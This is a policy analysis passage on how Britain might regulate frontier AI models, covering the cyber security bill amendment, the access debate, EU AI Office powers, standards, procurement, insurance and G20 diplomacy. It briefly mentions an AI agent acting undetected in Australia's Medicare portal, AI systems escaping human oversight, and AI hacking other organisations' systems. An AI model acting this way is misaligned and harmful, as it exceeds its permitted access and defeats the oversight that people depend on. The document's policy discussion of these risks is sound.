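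Pressure for a law continued. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, one speaker asked the government to put its AI principles on a statutory footing (Parallel Parliament, 2026). But Burnham's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that autumn that he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). Narayan argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that could outmanoeuvre human control, because the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it and its copyright law makes training a frontier model illegal.

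John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that this overstated the law. Copyright owners usually enforce their rights by suing, so a developer who trains on unlicensed material runs a financial risk but isn't forbidden to train. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, but dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence the training had happened in the UK. A British law on how labs build models would also miss nearly all of them because they train elsewhere, but a law on what they sell in Britain would at least reach their products.

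### The clause in the cyber security bill

The government turned instead to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, which updates 2018 rules protecting essential services such as energy and water. Organisations it covers would have to notify their regulator within 24 hours of discovering a serious incident and report more fully within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Pinsent Masons explains that regulators could impose penalties based on turnover.

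In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) said the government was considering how the Bill could cover AI, for example by requiring reports of near misses. The government tabled an amendment a week later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the aim modestly, as learning how AI-related security incidents happen and preventing repeats. Ministers would set the details in secondary legislation after consulting industry.

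In the critical opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) read the clause much more broadly. She wrote that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them test their own models and punish those that refuse. If an energy company used an AI model, the model's developer could come under the Bill as a critical supplier.

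Both descriptions could be accurate, since ministers often take wide powers for a narrow stated purpose. How much of the power anyone uses will depend on the secondary legislation. In *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026), Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks said that mandatory reporting would work only if the law clearly defined which organisations it covers and what counts as an incident. She added that months had passed before anyone detected and disclosed what an OpenAI agent had done in Australia's Medicare portal.

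Even on Smith's reading, the clause would do little for AISI's most useful work. AISI's best-documented successes are flaws it found before a model's release. A developer becomes a critical supplier because an essential service depends on its model, and by then the model is normally on sale. The clause might help when a lab offers a model only to selected organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, but only if a British essential service were one of them.

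The clause will also take time to pass and implement. Business Quarter reported that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the Bill on 24 November and that the Lords were due to consider it again on 7 December. Pinsent Masons quoted a warning that implementation would stretch into 2029, by which time the labs will have replaced today's models several times.

UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* proposes more drastic, last-resort powers for AI emergencies, including those caused by systems that escape human oversight. The government could use these powers to shut down a model in a British data centre but not one running in Virginia.

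### Reynolds, Byrne and the risk of losing access

On 18 November a committee of Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs published a report that asked for much more. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including the lack of any statutory power to obtain access to models and of any power to halt their deployment. The committee says voluntary cooperation can't guarantee that AISI sees a model before release, or that anything happens when AISI and a company disagree about whether the model is safe. It also suggests a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

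Business secretary Jonathan Reynolds said on the BBC on 6 December that the law should not require independent testing of AI models before release. He argued that Britain might lose access to frontier models as a result, and that no country could pass such a law alone. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

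"Access" here could mean British customers' access to new models, which might come late or never. It could also mean AISI's access to early copies, which officials feared losing, the Guardian reported. The evidence on these two risks is quite different.

For customers, the best evidence is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI. It covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and compares when each reached the United States, the EU and the UK.

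| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| **All releases delayed or withheld** | 11% | 7% |
| **Meta's releases delayed or withheld** | About 26% | About 15% |
| **Longest wait for the top-ranked model** | 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus | None |

GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases to regulation, so the risk Reynolds raises is real. But the main regulatory barrier appears to have been data protection law, especially where it affects training on personal data. Image, audio and video features seem to have faced greater barriers than text. Delays became rarer over time. In the first five months of 2026, the labs released every public model in the EU and UK as soon as in the United States, and the worst interruption of the year came from American export controls.

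Britain and the EU have similar data protection laws, yet Britain had fewer delays, even though it is the smaller market and therefore easier to skip. GovAI thinks this is probably because EU authorities enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. Labs seem to care more about whether rules are predictable than about whether a law exists.

Byrne can point to cases in which labs changed their products to stay in a market. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it about four weeks later with age checks and clearer privacy information. Neely (2026) reports in *AI agents* that in October 2026 Britain's Information Commission said ten of the largest developers had made or promised changes to comply with data protection law. The commission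 had not penalised anyone. It told ministers that current ways of training models are hard to reconcile with the law, so the law may yet change to suit the labs.

None of these regulators asked for an unreleased model. China requires some AI services to pass a security assessment before the public can use them, but the American labs also stay out of China for other reasons. California passed a law in 2025 that makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and no lab left, though most are based there. Reynolds is therefore wrong that a single jurisdiction can't regulate frontier AI, but no precedent shows how labs would respond to compulsory testing by a foreign government.

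Reynolds's argument is stronger for AISI's early access, because the obstacle there would be Washington. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, notes that the federal government has opposed even American states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. If British law obliged a lab to give AISI each new model before release, and the White House asked the lab to wait, as it did in September, the lab would almost certainly obey the White House. It would then have to delay its British launch or break British law. If it broke the law, ministers would have to either punish it or ignore the breach.

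A delay would hurt the government as well as consumers. Narayan told Parliament that two pilot programmes had used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the code of 18 government departments. University of Surrey researchers offer a partial answer. They argue that a country with limited resources gets more protection today from improving the basic security of its infrastructure than from training its own advanced model. The attacks they studied exploited old weaknesses, such as unpatched software, that can be fixed without the newest model.

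Labs would also find a fine easier to believe than a threat to ban models that British companies use. Suppose Britain could fine labs 3% of their worldwide revenue, as the EU can. The imaginary lab with $50 billion in revenue would face a fine of $1.5 billion, but it earns only $1 billion a year in Britain. If it expected that fine every year, it would do better to leave. In the EU, where it earns $5 billion a year, it would stay and either pay or comply. So a fine can make Britain's threat more credible but can't make it much larger than the value of the lab's British business.

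This favours Byrne as long as the duty is light. A law requiring a lab to let AISI test a model when it goes on sale in Britain, and to publish how it responded to the findings, would place little burden on the lab and would not require it to defy Washington. There is no evidence in the record that labs would abandon British customers over that. A duty to hand over models before their American release, or a power to postpone launches, would be far more likely to cause what Reynolds fears.

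The committee admits in its report that most of the leading developers are headquartered in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction, which is awkward for Byrne. His answer depends on their wanting British customers. It doesn't work for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because those developers may have no British sales to lose. AISI at least needs no legal right to test those models, though it sees them only after release.

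### Europe's powers and Britain's testers

The EU's AI Office has most of the powers the committee wants for Britain. If a company's documents aren't enough to show whether it complies, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for the source code. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

These powers took effect only in August 2026, and there appears to be no public case of the AI Office using them to compel access to a model. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed a release, but its data end in May, before enforcement began. The law also applies only to models on the EU market. When Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 to American organisations, the EU had no sale to regulate, and its cybersecurity agency had to ask for a copy.

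Labs mostly comply with the Act through a code of practice. Slaughter and May's *AI Act deadline missed as EU GPAI Code delayed until August* describes the code as voluntary and written by independent experts with input from interested parties. The experts finished it in July 2025, about two months late. Companies that follow the code can more easily show that they obey the law. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused.

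The code's safety chapter could give outside evaluators some influence. Signatories agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find suitable evaluators. The second exception could become a loophole if few evaluators are qualified. Even so, signing gives a company a reason to hire outside testers beyond wanting to know about its models' flaws.

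The AI Office buys some of the testing expertise it needs. In 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million to help it assess risks such as biological weapons and loss of control. That is a fraction of AISI's budget that year, but the AI Office doesn't need to match that budget if it can use methods developed by others, including the free Inspect software.

Britain's most realistic way to give its testing methods legal force may be the route CBEST took, in which the EU writes a British method into its own rules. That requires AISI to keep publishing methods that others can run without its help, and the EU to accept them despite their origin. Britain would influence how European authorities test models but would have no say over what they do with the results, and the AI Office would have no duty to share what it learned with Britain.

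Even the EU's market may not give it enough influence over open-weight models. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, suggests that developers might gradually adopt more responsible release practices to protect their reputation and keep their access to Europe. An order to withdraw a model has little effect on copies already downloaded, so such pressure has to work before release.

### Standards without a mandate

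AISI is also trying to influence labs by writing down good practice. In October 2026 it published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which disclaims any mandate to tell labs what to do. Like an IETF standard, it is voluntary, but following it would not connect labs to a network of other users. For their own benefit, labs would follow the parts that take little money or effort, but they would need another reason to follow the rest.

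Other institutions could give labs a reason to follow AISI's recommendations. A regulator might refer to them in its guidance, or a large customer might copy some into a contract. A court deciding whether a lab had taken reasonable care might also compare the lab's conduct with the recommendations, since they come from a respected government institute. That could lead labs to expect to bear a larger share of any harm, which would make expensive precautions more worthwhile. Labs know this, so they have a reason to lobby for vague wording, and AISI needs their cooperation to stay informed.

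International standards bodies have more authority but work slowly and mostly on other subjects. In 2023, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI. As with ISO/IEC 27001, an auditor checks the management system. The standard doesn't require anyone to attack the model, so a lab could be certified and still release a model with serious flaws.

The EU depends on standards bodies for the details of its own law. In *European standardization in flux*, Hennessy and Mügge used documents, observation of events and ten interviews, many off the record, to study how the EU tries to keep control of these bodies. The AI Act leaves much of the detail on high-risk systems to the European standards organisations CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, which coordinate with ISO and IEC. The Commission admits it has interfered in this work in exceptional ways, taking part directly in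 working-group discussions, especially about fundamental rights.

Hennessy and Mügge warn that such interference could damage the legitimacy of European standards. The interference also limits what British engineers could gain by taking part. The engineers' arguments will have the most influence on technical questions the Commission doesn't care about, which probably don't include how to test the most dangerous models.

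### Buyers and insurers

Governments and infrastructure companies buy a lot of software, and they can refuse to buy products that haven't been independently tested. In August, Woollacott (2026) reported in *UK gov floats new essential services measures* that British ministers were considering going further, with a ban on buying from risky vendors as part of the cyber security bill.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose a less drastic scheme. AISI would help write the requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service, which checks the competence of laboratories and inspectors, would certify the firms able to meet them. Government buyers would then have a list of approved testers, and certification might also help those testers win private customers. The government has estimated this assurance industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. The committee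 of MPs hopes Britain will export its services.

Under this scheme, a certified tester could fail a product and the buyer could act on the failure, a mechanism AISI lacks. Ministers would have to widen AISI's remit beyond research, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri worry about overstretching its staff. Because the testers would work for the vendors or the buyers, the scheme would also need safeguards against lenient marking, like CBEST's.

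The larger weakness of purchasing power is the lack of alternatives. A hospital can reject one supplier's scheduling software, but several suppliers may have built their products on the same American model. If the government refused every frontier model that failed a test, it might have to refuse all of them, including those that repair its own code. Purchasing power is more useful for choosing between a few acceptable models, or for requiring test results as a condition of purchase, than for keeping out an unsafe model.

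Insurers have a more direct interest in what evaluators find. *'Rogue' AI raises liability and insurance questions for developers and deployers* (Prickett, 2026) reports that they expect multi-million-dollar claims if people sue developers over what AI has done, and that cases of AI hacking other organisations' systems have increased their concern. Customers who deploy AI agents may also be liable. An insurer that charged them less for using a well-tested model would give labs a commercial reason to seek a good evaluation, much as London's marine insurers did for shipowners.

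That works only if the insurer sees the verdict, believes it predicts losses and offers the cover. Insurers have few past claims from which to estimate the cost of a jailbreak or a runaway agent. In late 2025 some American insurers responded to this uncertainty by asking regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies. An exclusion leaves customers to bear the losses themselves, which may make them more cautious, but it removes the insurer's reason to care whether one model is safer than another. Insurance also pays only up to the policy limit, so it does least about the rare catastrophe that worries AISI most.

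### Allies and the G20

Britain could also combine its market with others. If all the lab's foreign customers, about a third of its sales, were in countries that jointly imposed the same condition, the lab would risk about $8.3 billion in margin. Even at a one-in-four chance of exclusion, its expected loss would exceed the condition's $1.5 billion cost. Neither Britain nor the EU had secured that condition alone at those odds.

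Governments would find it hard to act together because the rule would burden them too. Each would prefer that the others risk losing models while it kept its own access, and a lab could offer early access to whichever country withdrew first.

The existing network of AI institutes, which includes the United States, doesn't attempt anything of the kind. Its members compare methods and run joint tests, and in late 2025 it replaced "safety" in its name with measurement, evaluation and science. The network could still make its members' findings easier to use. If several institutes ran the same tests in Inspect, a government without its own team could rely on the shared result, and a lab would find that result harder to dismiss than one from Britain alone. But Washington could weaken the arrangement by deciding which institutes see new models, and members that depend on American intelligence would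 hesitate to publish against its wishes.

Britain's next opportunity is its G20 presidency in 2027. Breese reports that Burnham has said he will put AI "centre stage" and follow it with a "new global code". The committee wants a convention on AI safety and security, and published a call for evidence on how Britain might secure one. Unlike a code, which can be a statement of good intentions, a convention would normally bind the countries that ratify it. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so it is broad enough to address the problem, but agreement would be difficult. Reynolds describes much of the AI race as competition between those two powers. If he means that Britain can't regulate alone, he would have to look for partners through the presidency.

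A binding agreement would also need a way to detect cheating, and a skilled country with a modest market could contribute a good deal to this. Narayan said in an October statement that Britain would explore using its hardware experience to verify claims about how companies develop and run AI. For instance, a device might confirm how much computing power a data centre had used for training without revealing the model. Washington and Beijing are unlikely to trust each other's inspectors, so both might accept a third country's method if their own engineers could take it apart and check it.
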